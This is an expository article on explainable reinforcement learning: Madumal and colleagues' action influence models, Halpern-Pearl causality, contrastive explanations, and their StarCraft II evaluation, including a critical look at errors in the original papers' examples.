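# Causal explanations of model-free reinforcement learning agents and what user studies show about their quality

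## Background on learned behaviour, causal models and explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have used the method to teach programs to play Go, control robots and run traffic signals (Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Many such agents are model-free, meaning they learn which actions bring more reward without learning to predict how the environment responds. A model-free agent can play a game very well and still contain nothing that directly explains why it chose an action.

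One way around this is to give the agent a separate causal model and generate the answers from that. Madumal, Miller and colleagues introduced this approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020) and tested it with 120 people. The same group extended it in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), with a study of 90 people. The mathematics comes from a theory of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and the idea of a good explanation comes from psychology and philosophy.

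### What a model-free agent learns

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes the situation at one moment, here as a list of values for a handful of variables. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function assigns a number to taking an action in a state.

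A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Discounting makes the agent prefer earlier rewards but still lets it work towards later ones.

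Many algorithms get at the policy through a value function. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write Q(s, a) for the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy this quantity satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Anyone who has the transition probabilities P and the rewards R can solve the equation by calculation. A model-based agent is in roughly this position: it starts with a model of the environment or builds one from its experience, and it can run that model forward to see where an action would lead. A model-free agent never forms P or R explicitly. It acts, observes the reward and the state that follows, and adjusts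 its estimate of Q (or, in some algorithms, the policy directly) a little each time.

Suppose that such an agent has learned a value of 7.3 for one action and 6.1 for another, so it takes the first. The only reason available inside the agent is that the first value is higher, because training has averaged away the events that made it so. "Why not the other action?" is harder still to answer, because the answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Madumal and colleagues point out that a policy alone contains no information about possible worlds that did not occur.

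### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* divides the variables into two sets. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent background conditions that are taken for granted. Endogenous variables each have an equation in the model that determines their value. The paper calls an assignment of values to the exogenous variables a context. If no variable feeds back into its own causes, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, since the equations can be solved in order.

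The equations work like assignments in a programming language, in that the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. For example, if X = Y + U, with Y at 3 and U at 2, then X is 5. If somebody forces X to be 9, Y stays at 3. The causal graph shows these directions of influence, with a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from Y to X whenever the equation for X depends on Y. It does not show the form of the dependence, so two quite different models can have the same graph.

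An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value by replacing the variable's equation with that value and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing the value. Deng and colleagues use the example of sailors and scurvy, in which eating fruit raises the intake of vitamin C and vitamin C prevents the disease. Observing the sailors who ate fruit shows the health of that subgroup, whose members may differ from the rest in other ways, whereas intervening on fruit shows how healthy the whole crew would be if everyone had to eat it. To compute a counterfactual for one sick sailor who ate only meat, one keeps the exogenous variables at their actual values for that sailor, sets fruit to "yes" and solves the equations again.

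### Actual causes, and a robot that delivers coffee

General causal knowledge, such as "fruit prevents scurvy", does not identify the cause of a particular event, which is called an actual cause. The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, familiar from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if she had not thrown.

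Halpern and Pearl therefore define an actual cause by three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the effect both really occurred.
2. There is some other value of the cause under which the effect would not have occurred, where one may hold certain other variables fixed while checking.
3. The cause is minimal, so that no smaller part of it already passes the first two conditions.

The second condition is the counterfactual test, and its wording has changed more than once. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest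 fire. Halpern also proves that if a single variable passes the but-for test, it is a cause under every version of the definition.

A small example from the planning literature, which *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* takes up, shows the definitions at work. A robot has to bring a user coffee. Six variables, each 0 or 1, describe the state: whether the robot is at the user's location (L), whether it has coffee (C), whether it is wet, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is raining, and whether the user has coffee (Usr). The robot can go somewhere, buy coffee, get an umbrella or deliver the coffee. Rain is exogenous, since nothing the robot does affects it. The other five variables are endogenous. The user has coffee only if the robot has coffee and is in the right place:

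Usr = C ∧ L, or equivalently Usr = min(C, L).

| Robot has coffee (C) | Robot at user's location (L) | User has coffee (Usr) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first row is what happened, setting C to 0 and leaving L at 1 changes Usr to min(0, 1) = 0, so C = 1 is an actual cause of the user having coffee. Setting L to 0 instead shows that L = 1 is an actual cause too. The pair (C = 1, L = 1) is not an actual cause, because each half passes the test alone and so the pair is not minimal. Halpern reaches the same conclusion about a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and a dropped match.

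The example printed in the distal-explanations paper differs on these points. Its equation is Usr = C + L, which gives 2 when both conditions hold, a value the variable cannot take. If the plus sign is read as a logical "or", the user would get coffee whenever the robot had some, wherever the robot was. The paper also swaps the symbols for the exogenous and endogenous sets and names C and L together as the actual cause. That would be correct for an "or" under Halpern's 2015 definition, but the paper describes the equation as requiring both variables to be true. These look like slips in a textbook illustration, and the method does not depend on them.

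Two features of the formalism matter more. First, only endogenous variables can be causes, so nothing that a model omits or treats as background can appear in its explanations. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a virtue because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation. Second, the robot's actions don't appear in the equation, although buying the coffee made C equal to 1. For this reason, the action influence model, an extension that Madumal and colleagues built for learning agents, ties each causal link to an action.

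### From causes to explanations

An explanation consists of an explanandum, the thing to be explained, and an explanans, whatever one offers to explain it. In "the user has coffee because the robot brought some", the explanandum is that the user has coffee, and the explanans is that the robot brought some.

What counts as an explanation depends on what the listener knows as well as on the equations. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl treat an explanation as a fact that someone does not know for certain and that, if true, would be an actual cause of what is being explained. Someone who can see the robot standing at the desk, but not what it is carrying, already knows "it was here", so only "it had coffee" tells them something new.

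Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification shows why a decision was good, but need not describe how it was made. The two are easy to confuse with a trained agent, because a causal model of the environment may show that an action was sensible even though the agent chose it on some other basis.

### How people explain things to each other

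Much of the motivation for the causal approach came from Miller's survey, which drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The survey mixes philosophical argument with experimental results, and the two deserve different weight.

Philosophers have argued that people explain events by citing causes, and experiments support this view. Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people collisions between balls and tracked their eyes while they judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants' gaze followed the path that the ball would have taken, which suggests that they simulated the counterfactual to judge the cause. Miller concludes that people find explanations that cite probabilities less satisfying than those that cite causes, so it will probably be hard to give a satisfying explanation for an agent whose only reason for acting is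 an expected return.

The claim that explanations are contrastive also began with philosophers. On this view, every why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?", even when Q goes unspoken. Peter Lipton calls P the fact and Q the foil, and holds that a good answer cites a causal difference between the two. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. The contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. To explain why a program labels a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to cite eight legs instead of six, without mentioning the eyes or wings.

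Chin-Parker and Cantelon tested a version of this idea by asking some participants to describe pictures of robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned more features overall, while the explainers picked out the ones that separated the categories. Results like this support the claim that contrast guides what people select, but they do not establish that every "why" question has an implicit foil. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some do not, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole uninterrupted causal chain behind it.

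People select only a few causes when they explain an event. One experiment used a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and the psychologist Denis Hilton later counted over 20 events and 30 causes in its causal chain. Hardly anyone would want to hear them all. In Miller's terms, a program that prints its full causal chain has only done causal attribution, and the user still has to work out the explanation.

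User studies provide evidence about which questions people ask. Madumal and colleagues credit Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) with the finding that users most want answers to "why" and "why not" questions. Miller, describing user studies by Lim and Dey, reports only that "why not" questions were common. That research used context-aware applications, which are programs that react to their user's circumstances, so applying its findings to game-playing agents is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

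The support for citing goals is the weakest. Madumal and colleagues cite McClure and Hilton (1997) as showing that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action, so they include the agent's rewards in every explanation. But the subtitle of McClure and Hilton's paper is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", which suggests that goals are not always the most important thing to mention. The distal-explanations paper cites the same source only for the weaker claim that explanations should refer to goals in some form.

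Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that what holds for explanations between people should also hold for explanations from machines, because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will expect the same sort of explanation from them. This is plausible, but only user studies can settle it. Miller also notes that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand. This complicates such studies, because a convincing explanation can win trust without helping the listener understand.

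### The StarCraft II task

Most of the examples that follow, and the main user studies, involve an agent playing StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's base. Players act in real time and see only part of the map. The full game has an enormous number of states and actions. Madumal and colleagues reduced it to a match between two sides in which the agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train a marine (a basic soldier), and attack. Supply depots raise the number of units a player may have, and a player needs a barracks to train marines.

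Nine variables describe the state. Puiutta and Veith give the key:

| Symbol | State variable |
|---|---|
| W | number of workers |
| S | number of supply depots |
| B | number of barracks |
| E | enemy location |
| Aₙ | number of allied units |
| Aₕ | health of allied units |
| Aₗ | location of allied units |
| Dᵤ | enemy units destroyed |
| D_b | enemy buildings destroyed |

The agent earns reward only for destroying enemy units and buildings. In one situation that Madumal and colleagues describe, it has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 allied units, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It then builds another supply depot, which brings no immediate reward. The depot leads to reward only later, by making possible a larger army that then attacks. Someone who asks why the agent built the depot needs to be told at least part of that sequence.

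## The action influence model and answers to "why" questions

An ordinary causal graph can show that supply depots allow a larger army and that a larger army destroys more of the enemy, but not which action brings about each step. Madumal and colleagues therefore put the agent's actions on the arrows of their action influence model.

### Definition

The model begins with a signature, which lists its ingredients:

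Sₐ = (U, V, R, A).

An action influence model is a pair (Sₐ, F), where Sₐ is the signature and F is a set of structural equations. The signature consists of the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, a function R that gives the range of values each variable can take, and the agent's set of actions A. Without A, it is the signature of an ordinary structural causal model. An ordinary model has one equation for each endogenous variable, whereas an action influence model has a separate equation for each action that influences the variable. F[X, A] gives the effect of action A on variable X. Reward variables are the nodes with no outgoing arrows.

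The equations now include the coffee robot's actions, so F[C, buy coffee] sets C to 1. Choosing an action resembles an intervention because it changes the equation that determines a variable. But an intervention replaces the equation with a fixed value, whereas an action replaces it with another equation that has its own inputs. In StarCraft II, for instance, the number of allied units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains marines.

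Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, describe an action influence model as a set of ordinary causal models, one per action, with |A| × |V| equations in all. They compare it with a single ordinary causal model, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt in a world of two squares. The ordinary model treats the action as one more node, so whether the first square is clean at the next step depends on whether it is clean now, where the robot is, and what the robot does. Splitting the model by action removes most of these dependencies. After a move left or right, the square is clean if it was clean before, and the robot's position matters only when it sucks up dirt.

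By that count the StarCraft II model would need 4 × 9 = 36 equations. The graph that Madumal and colleagues drew needs only five, because most actions have no arrow into most variables:

| Action | Variable it changes | Direct causes | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot (Aₛ) | S | W | F[S, Aₛ](W) |
| Build barracks (A_b) | B | W | F[B, A_b](W) |
| Train marine (Aₘ) | Aₙ | S, B | F[Aₙ, Aₘ](S, B) |
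| Attack (Aₐ) | Dᵤ | Aₙ, Aₕ, Aₗ, E | F[Dᵤ, Aₐ](Aₙ, Aₕ, Aₗ, E) |
| Attack (Aₐ) | D_b | Aₙ, Aₕ, Aₗ, E | F[D_b, Aₐ](Aₙ, Aₕ, Aₗ, E) |

The number of workers, the enemy's location, and the army's health and location have no incoming arrows, so no action in the model changes them. Attacking also doesn't reduce the number of allied units in the model, although it often does in the game. An answer from this graph can therefore mention what an attack destroys, but not the allied units lost in it.

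### Drawing the graph and fitting the equations

Producing an explanation takes three phases. A person draws the graph, a program fits the equations while the agent trains, and a search through the graph then finds the answer.

In the first phase, the person chooses the variables and the direction of the arrows between them. Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying the direction of causation by hand is much easier than learning how the whole environment behaves, and that data can test the assumptions afterwards, though they do not report such a test. Their argument is convincing for StarCraft II, since anyone who knows the rules knows that barracks come before marines, but in other settings nobody may know the structure in advance. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a summary of his doctoral work, Madumal (2020) concedes that a ready-made graph is not always available,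 especially in fully autonomous domains. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the hand-crafted causal model as the shortcoming of the group's follow-up method, which uses the same kind of graph. Later researchers have tried to learn the graph from data.

The second phase uses experience replay, a common technique in which a program stores an agent's experience and trains on random samples of it. At each time step the program saves a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws batches of records at random and uses each one to update only the equations that belong to the action in that record. A record in which the agent built a supply depot updates F[S, Aₛ](W) and nothing else. Any regression method will do. With linear regression, the equation for depots has the form

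S = β₀ + β₁W,

and training adjusts the two coefficients to fit the records. If they came out at β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 0.5, say, the equation would predict 3 depots for an agent with 12 workers.

This equation predicts the number of depots from the number of workers alone. It can't add one to the previous number of depots, which is what building a depot does, because the definition of a structural equation excludes the variable itself from the inputs. At best, the regression can learn how many depots the agent usually has just after building one, for a given number of workers. The coefficients therefore reflect the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game, and an agent with a different build order would produce a different equation for the same game.

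Such an equation may capture a causal effect or just a correlation, depending on what else influenced the agent's choice. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning from its own experience is well placed to find causal effects. In their example, a hockey player decides whether to shoot, and an injury affects both the decision and the chance of scoring. A coach who doesn't know about the injury may misjudge the effect of shooting, while the player can take it into account. They show that the probability of an outcome given an action equals the action's causal effect if one also conditions on all the direct causes of the action. The agent can still learn causal effects from stored experience as long as the policies that produced it used the same observations as the policy the agent is learning.

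The equations in the action influence model do not meet this condition. The agent's decision to build a depot can depend on its whole state, but F[S, Aₛ] conditions only on the number of workers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the fitted effects may still be about right, though this is not guaranteed. Madumal and colleagues do not report how well the equations predict the effects of actions.

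### Reading an explanation off the graph

To explain an action, the program first gives every variable in the model its value in the current state. Madumal and colleagues call this assignment the actual instantiation. The exogenous variables then no longer matter, because nothing is left for them to determine. Next the program finds the action's head node, the variable that the action's arrow points to. From there it follows the arrows to every reward variable it can reach. The path from the head node to the rewards is the causal chain.

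A complete explanation of the action consists of three groups of variables, with their current values:

- the head node
- the reward variables at the end of the chain
- all the variables in between.

Take the question "Why did you build a supply depot?" in the StarCraft II situation described earlier. The arrow for building a depot runs from W to S, so S is the head node. An arrow leads from S to Aₙ, and two more lead from Aₙ to Dᵤ and D_b. The complete explanation is

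(S = 1), (Aₙ = 22), (Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7).

The explanation is that the agent built a supply depot because more depots allow more allied units, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. Barracks are left out, although the agent cannot train marines without them, because they are a second cause of army size and don't lie on the causal path that starts from supply depots.

In a large graph, the complete chain could overwhelm the listener, so Madumal and colleagues also define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the head node, the reward variables and the immediate predecessors of the reward variables. The head node gives the immediate reason for the action. The predecessors are included because a reward is just a number, and the variables that directly produce it describe the goal in terms a person can understand.

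The StarCraft II example never shows this rule at work. The chain for a supply depot has one variable between the head node and the rewards, army size, and it stays because it is also the immediate predecessor of the rewards. The chains for the other three actions are no longer than this one, so for every action in the graph the minimally complete explanation is as long as the complete one. A more detailed graph might run from depots to the unit limit, then to marines in training, army size and destroyed units. The minimally complete explanation would then mention depots, army size and destroyed units, and leave out the unit limit and the marines in training. (Madumal and colleagues also describe the rule informally as keeping the first and last arrows of the chain with the nodes at both ends. That would keep the unit limit as well, so the informal version and the formal definition do not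 quite match.)

Unlike Halpern and Pearl's definition, the rule does not depend on what the listener already knows. Madumal and colleagues assume that they know nothing about the listener, so a StarCraft expert and a beginner get the same answer.

A "why" answer does not use the fitted equations. It takes its path from the graph and its values from the current state, so it would be the same even if the second phase failed completely. Two agents with very different strategies would also get the same explanation for building a depot in the same state. The program needs the equations for "why not" questions, where it has to work out values for a situation that did not occur.

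The definition also doesn't use the test for an actual cause. A path from depots to destroyed units means that depots can affect the number of units destroyed, not that this particular depot will. If the agent already had far more supply than it needed, an extra depot would make no difference, but the program would still give the same reason for building it.

These answers are more informative for some actions than for others. For an attack, the head nodes are the reward variables, so the explanation amounts to saying that the agent attacked in order to destroy things. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) make this objection to action influence models in general in *CausalXRL*. They argue that each type of unit in a strategy game can do only certain things, so a link from attacking units to the enemy's base is present whenever those units are destroying the base, and a person learns little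 from it that they couldn't see by watching. They are promoting a rival method, but they are right about attacks. The objection is weaker for supply depots, because someone new to StarCraft II can watch the agent build one without realising that depots affect the size of the army.

### What "without a model" means

Explaining a model-free agent with a causal model is somewhat paradoxical, because the agent acts without a model of its environment. The argument for using one is that a "why not" question is about what another action would have done. The policy alone cannot answer this, and the agent has no model that could.

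The agent has no model in the sense that matters here, because it never learns the transition and reward functions explicitly, but it might still learn something like them implicitly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make irreversible mistakes. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could predict where the agent would later move and in which direction it would push each box. The agent formed these plans before acting and revised the bad ones. Altering the plans inside the network changed the agent's behaviour to match.

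Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more general result. They consider agents that receive a goal as input and can achieve many different goals, including goals made up of several steps. By offering such an agent a choice between two goals and seeing which one it pursues, one learns which it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices reveal the transition probabilities of the environment. If P is a true probability and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent, then

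|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For an agent that performs optimally on goals of up to 101 steps, this pins down a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though random agents yield a less accurate model.

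Neither line of work shows that the StarCraft II agent contains a model. Bush and colleagues studied one type of network, which does several rounds of computation before each move, on one puzzle. The theorem from Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that can pursue many goals, while the StarCraft II agent has a single fixed reward. Richens and colleagues also prove that one cannot infer anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its actions. Even where a network does contain an implicit model, getting answers out of it requires separate research. So it's fair to say that the agent has no model that someone could simply consult.

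The next premise is that a "why not" question asks what another action would have done. Schulte and Poupart distinguish two versions of such a question. "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" leaves the outcome of the pass open. "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" starts from a known outcome and asks how the same occasion would have gone differently. They show that, for an agent learning from its own experience, ordinary conditional probabilities can answer the open version, while the hindsight version requires a causal model. A question about why the agent is building a depot rather than barracks is usually open, because the game is still going on. The agent's Q-values provide part of the answer, since they estimate the return from building barracks, but they don't describe what would have happened to the base, the army or the enemy.

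Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that one cannot in general work backwards from an agent's values to the events behind them. Their example is an agent that first chooses between two routes. On either route it then makes one more choice, with a reward of 2 or 1. Both first moves have a value of 2, so one cannot tell from the values which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that one has to collect the missing information while the agent is training. Their method keeps a second table alongside the Q-values, which records how often the agent expects to visit each future state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these entries by the rewards and summing the results gives the Q-values exactly, at least when the agent stores its values in a table rather than a neural network.

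Richens and colleagues do recover a model from a policy, but they can ask the agent about as many goals as they like and learn something from each, while Yau and colleagues start from values for a single reward. The StarCraft II agent also has a single reward, so the third premise holds for it, and the policy alone does not contain the answer.

Explaining the agent's actions therefore requires learning a model, even if the agent does not learn one. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may look like learning the environment's dynamics, as a model-based agent does, and that learning those dynamics is difficult. They reply that they learn only the structural equations, with the graph given, and need only an approximation good enough to explain particular cases. The agent has no model, but the system that produces the explanations includes an approximate and partial model of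 the environment.

Planning probably needs a more accurate model than explanation does. A planner feeds its predictions back into the model to look several steps ahead, so errors build up, and a small error can change which action looks best. The explanation that depots allow a larger army remains true even if the model's estimate of how much larger is far off. Yu and colleagues describe the original action influence models as too inaccurate for training an agent, and they built a more accurate causal model partly so that they could use the same model for training and explanation.

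*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests a planner in artificial environments with 10 or 20 variables. The planner uses a learned causal model to simulate the effects of each possible action three steps ahead, and rejects actions that look unsafe. A score of 0 means it commits as few safety violations as a planner that knows the true equations, and a score of 1 means it commits as many as a planner that assumes nothing will change. With 10 variables, the learned causal graph was correct in all 15 runs, yet the planner scored 0.25. Giving it the true graph made little difference (0.24). With 20 variables it scored 0.41. So even with a perfect graph, a planner falls well short of the ideal if the equations relating its variables are only approximately right.

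This supports the claim that planning is hard, but not the claim that a rough model is good enough for explanation. The second claim has to be tested separately, and Madumal and colleagues propose a way to do that.

### Predicting the agent's next action

The test is a version of task prediction carried out by a program instead of a person. Madumal and colleagues reason that a model which cannot predict what the agent will do next will be of no use to someone trying to understand the agent. The program makes its prediction in three steps:

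1. It puts the current state into every fitted equation to get a predicted next value for each variable.
2. It takes the absolute difference between each predicted value and the variable's current value.
3. It predicts the action whose equation has the largest difference.

Suppose the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 allied units. The equations predict three depots, two barracks and 23 units, with no change in the numbers destroyed. The largest gap is the two missing depots, so the program predicts that the agent will build a depot. This assumes that the agent tries to follow the best policy and will take whichever action does most to correct its current position. The assumption makes sense because the equations, as described above, predict the level that a variable usually has after the action, so the gap shows how far the agent is below its usual level.

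The rule is crude, and Madumal and colleagues call it an approximation. As printed, it compares raw differences across variables with very different scales, so a gap of five soldiers outweighs a gap of two depots. It also treats a surplus the same as a shortage.

They tested the rule on StarCraft II and five standard reinforcement learning problems, with agents trained by six algorithms. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in MountainCar it drives a car with a weak engine up a hill, in Taxi it picks up passengers and drops them off, in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft, and in BipedalWalker it makes a two-legged robot walk. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 episodes after training for three ways of fitting the equations. The column for random guessing assumes every action is equally likely.

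| Domain | State variables | Actions | Random guessing | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 | 50% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 33% | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 17% | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 25% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 (continuous) | – | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
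| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 25% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

In the five domains with discrete actions, the predictions are much better than random guessing. Linear regression is about as accurate as the neural network and faster to fit, taking 0.144 seconds for the StarCraft II equations compared with 3.33 seconds for the network. Madumal and colleagues conclude that linear regression is adequate in most cases. They attribute the high accuracy in StarCraft II to its clear causal structure, and note that their strong assumption of linearity worked there for a reduced game with only nine variables. The model therefore works best in the domain they chose for their user study, and its results in the other domains better indicate how it would perform elsewhere.

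I would not read too much into the 94.7%, however.

Madumal and colleagues do not report how often the agent takes its most common action. If it spends most of the game attacking, always predicting "attack" would also score well. More importantly, the test measures whether the model predicts what the agent does. A "why not" answer depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so a model could pass the test and still be wrong about the effects of the actions the agent rejects.

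BipedalWalker has the lowest accuracy because an action influence model needs separate equations for each action, and the walker has infinitely many possible actions. At every step, it sets the strength of four motors, each to any value within a range. The model learns an action's equations only from records in which the agent took that action, but the agent will almost never take exactly the same continuous action twice. Dividing each motor's range into 10 levels would make the number of actions finite, but there would still be 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 actions, most of them with few records or none.

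Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by returning to a single causal model that takes the action as an input. Their network learns weights that show how much each variable depends on each of its causes under a given action. To explain an action, they keep only the links whose weights exceed a threshold, which produces an action influence graph for that action without learning a separate model.

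## Answers to "why not" questions

A "why not" question involves two causal chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the action the questioner had in mind. Madumal and colleagues compute the values on the second chain from the fitted equations and report how the two chains differ.

### Simulating the alternative

Call the action the agent took A and the alternative B. The counterfactual instantiation for B gives the variables their values in two steps:

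1. The direct causes of B's effect keep their current values.
2. The variables that B would affect, from its head node to the rewards, get new values from the structural equations, solved in order.

If B is building barracks, the only direct cause of the number of barracks is the number of workers, which stays at 12. The equation F[B, A_b] gives a number of barracks for 12 workers, F[Aₙ, Aₘ] gives an army size for that number of barracks, and the two attack equations give the units and buildings destroyed. The army equation also needs the number of supply depots. The definition does not mention depots, which are not on the barracks chain, but the natural choice is to use their current number. The army and attack equations are for training and attacking, so the simulation assumes that the agent would do both after building the barracks.

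A minimally complete contrastive explanation consists of the variables on A's chain whose values differ from the simulated ones, those simulated values, and A's reward variables.

### The difference condition

The rule for comparing the chains comes from Miller (2018), who put Lipton's idea of a causal difference between fact and foil into mathematical form in *Contrastive Explanation*. Lipton's exact wording, the difference condition, requires a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In Miller's version, the answer is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, which lists the same variables twice with different values. The pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

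1. X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two halves have no value in common: (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅.
5. No further variable could join X without breaking one of the other conditions.

The fourth is the difference condition. Miller illustrates it with the program from the spider and beetle example, which also recognises bees and flies. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the answer is the stinger and the four wings. Having six legs is also a cause of the label "bee", since the program would not have given it to a creature with five, but the answer leaves it out because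 flies have six legs too. Miller proves that changing the cited differences is enough to produce the foil. In this example, removing the stinger and two of the wings changes the output to "fly".

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, write the fourth condition more plainly, as xᵢ ≠ yᵢ for every variable cited. They also find faults in Miller's full definition of an explanation that come from Halpern and Pearl's original definition. Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match would start a forest fire, and that someone does not know whether either occurred. The original definition then yields no explanation of the fire, because it requires the person to be certain of the fire beforehand. Madumal and colleagues use only the difference condition, so these faults do not affect their method.

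Their printed definition selects the largest set of variables for which the overlap between the actual and counterfactual values is *not* empty, which is the opposite of Miller's condition. Taken literally, a single matching value would be enough to keep every variable, including those that are the same in both cases. But in the next sentence they cite Miller and say that the method explains only what differs. That is the intended rule, and the inequality sign is almost certainly a typo.

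A second, more important departure from Miller is that the cited variables in the action influence graph, such as the number of depots and the size of the army, are effects of the action, whereas those in Miller's examples are causes of the decision. Wings and stingers lead the program to its label, and in a planning example, goals and preconditions lead the planner to its action. The answer therefore contrasts what two actions would bring about, which in Miller's terms may justify the agent's choice without explaining it. Miller's proof also doesn't apply, because changing the cited values might not make the agent switch to the other action.

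### Why a supply depot and not barracks

Madumal and colleagues return to the situation from the "why" example, where the agent builds a supply depot, and have the user ask, "Why not build barracks?" They give these values for the two states:

| | W | S | B | Aₙ | Dᵤ | D_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Counterfactual state | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

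Only the number of supply depots differs, so the contrastive explanation is

(S = 1), (S = 3), (Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7).

A template turns this into a sentence explaining that building a supply depot is "more desirable" in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits the numbers 1 and 3.

The example's counterfactual values do not match the definition. The causal chain for barracks runs from B to Aₙ and then to Dᵤ and D_b. Those four variables should get simulated values, and S, which is not on the chain, should stay at 1. Instead, S changes and the other four stay the same. S also cannot be a difference between the two chains, because it appears on only one of them. The chains share army size and the two reward variables, but each of these has the same actual and counterfactual value in the table, so applying the difference condition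 strictly would leave nothing to contrast.

The 3 probably comes from the equation for the action the agent actually took, F[S, Aₛ](W), evaluated at 12 workers. Madumal and colleagues say that the example requires the "optimal/maximum value" of S. On this reading, the second row of the table is a target rather than the result of building barracks. The agent is two depots short of its target and already has the right number of barracks, so it builds a depot.

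That is a sensible answer, and an example in a preprint of the paper follows the same reasoning more clearly. In that example, the agent trains marines and the user again asks why it didn't build barracks. The answer begins with the number of barracks (2, "which is optimal"), so it addresses what the user asked about, whereas the published sentence mentions only depots.

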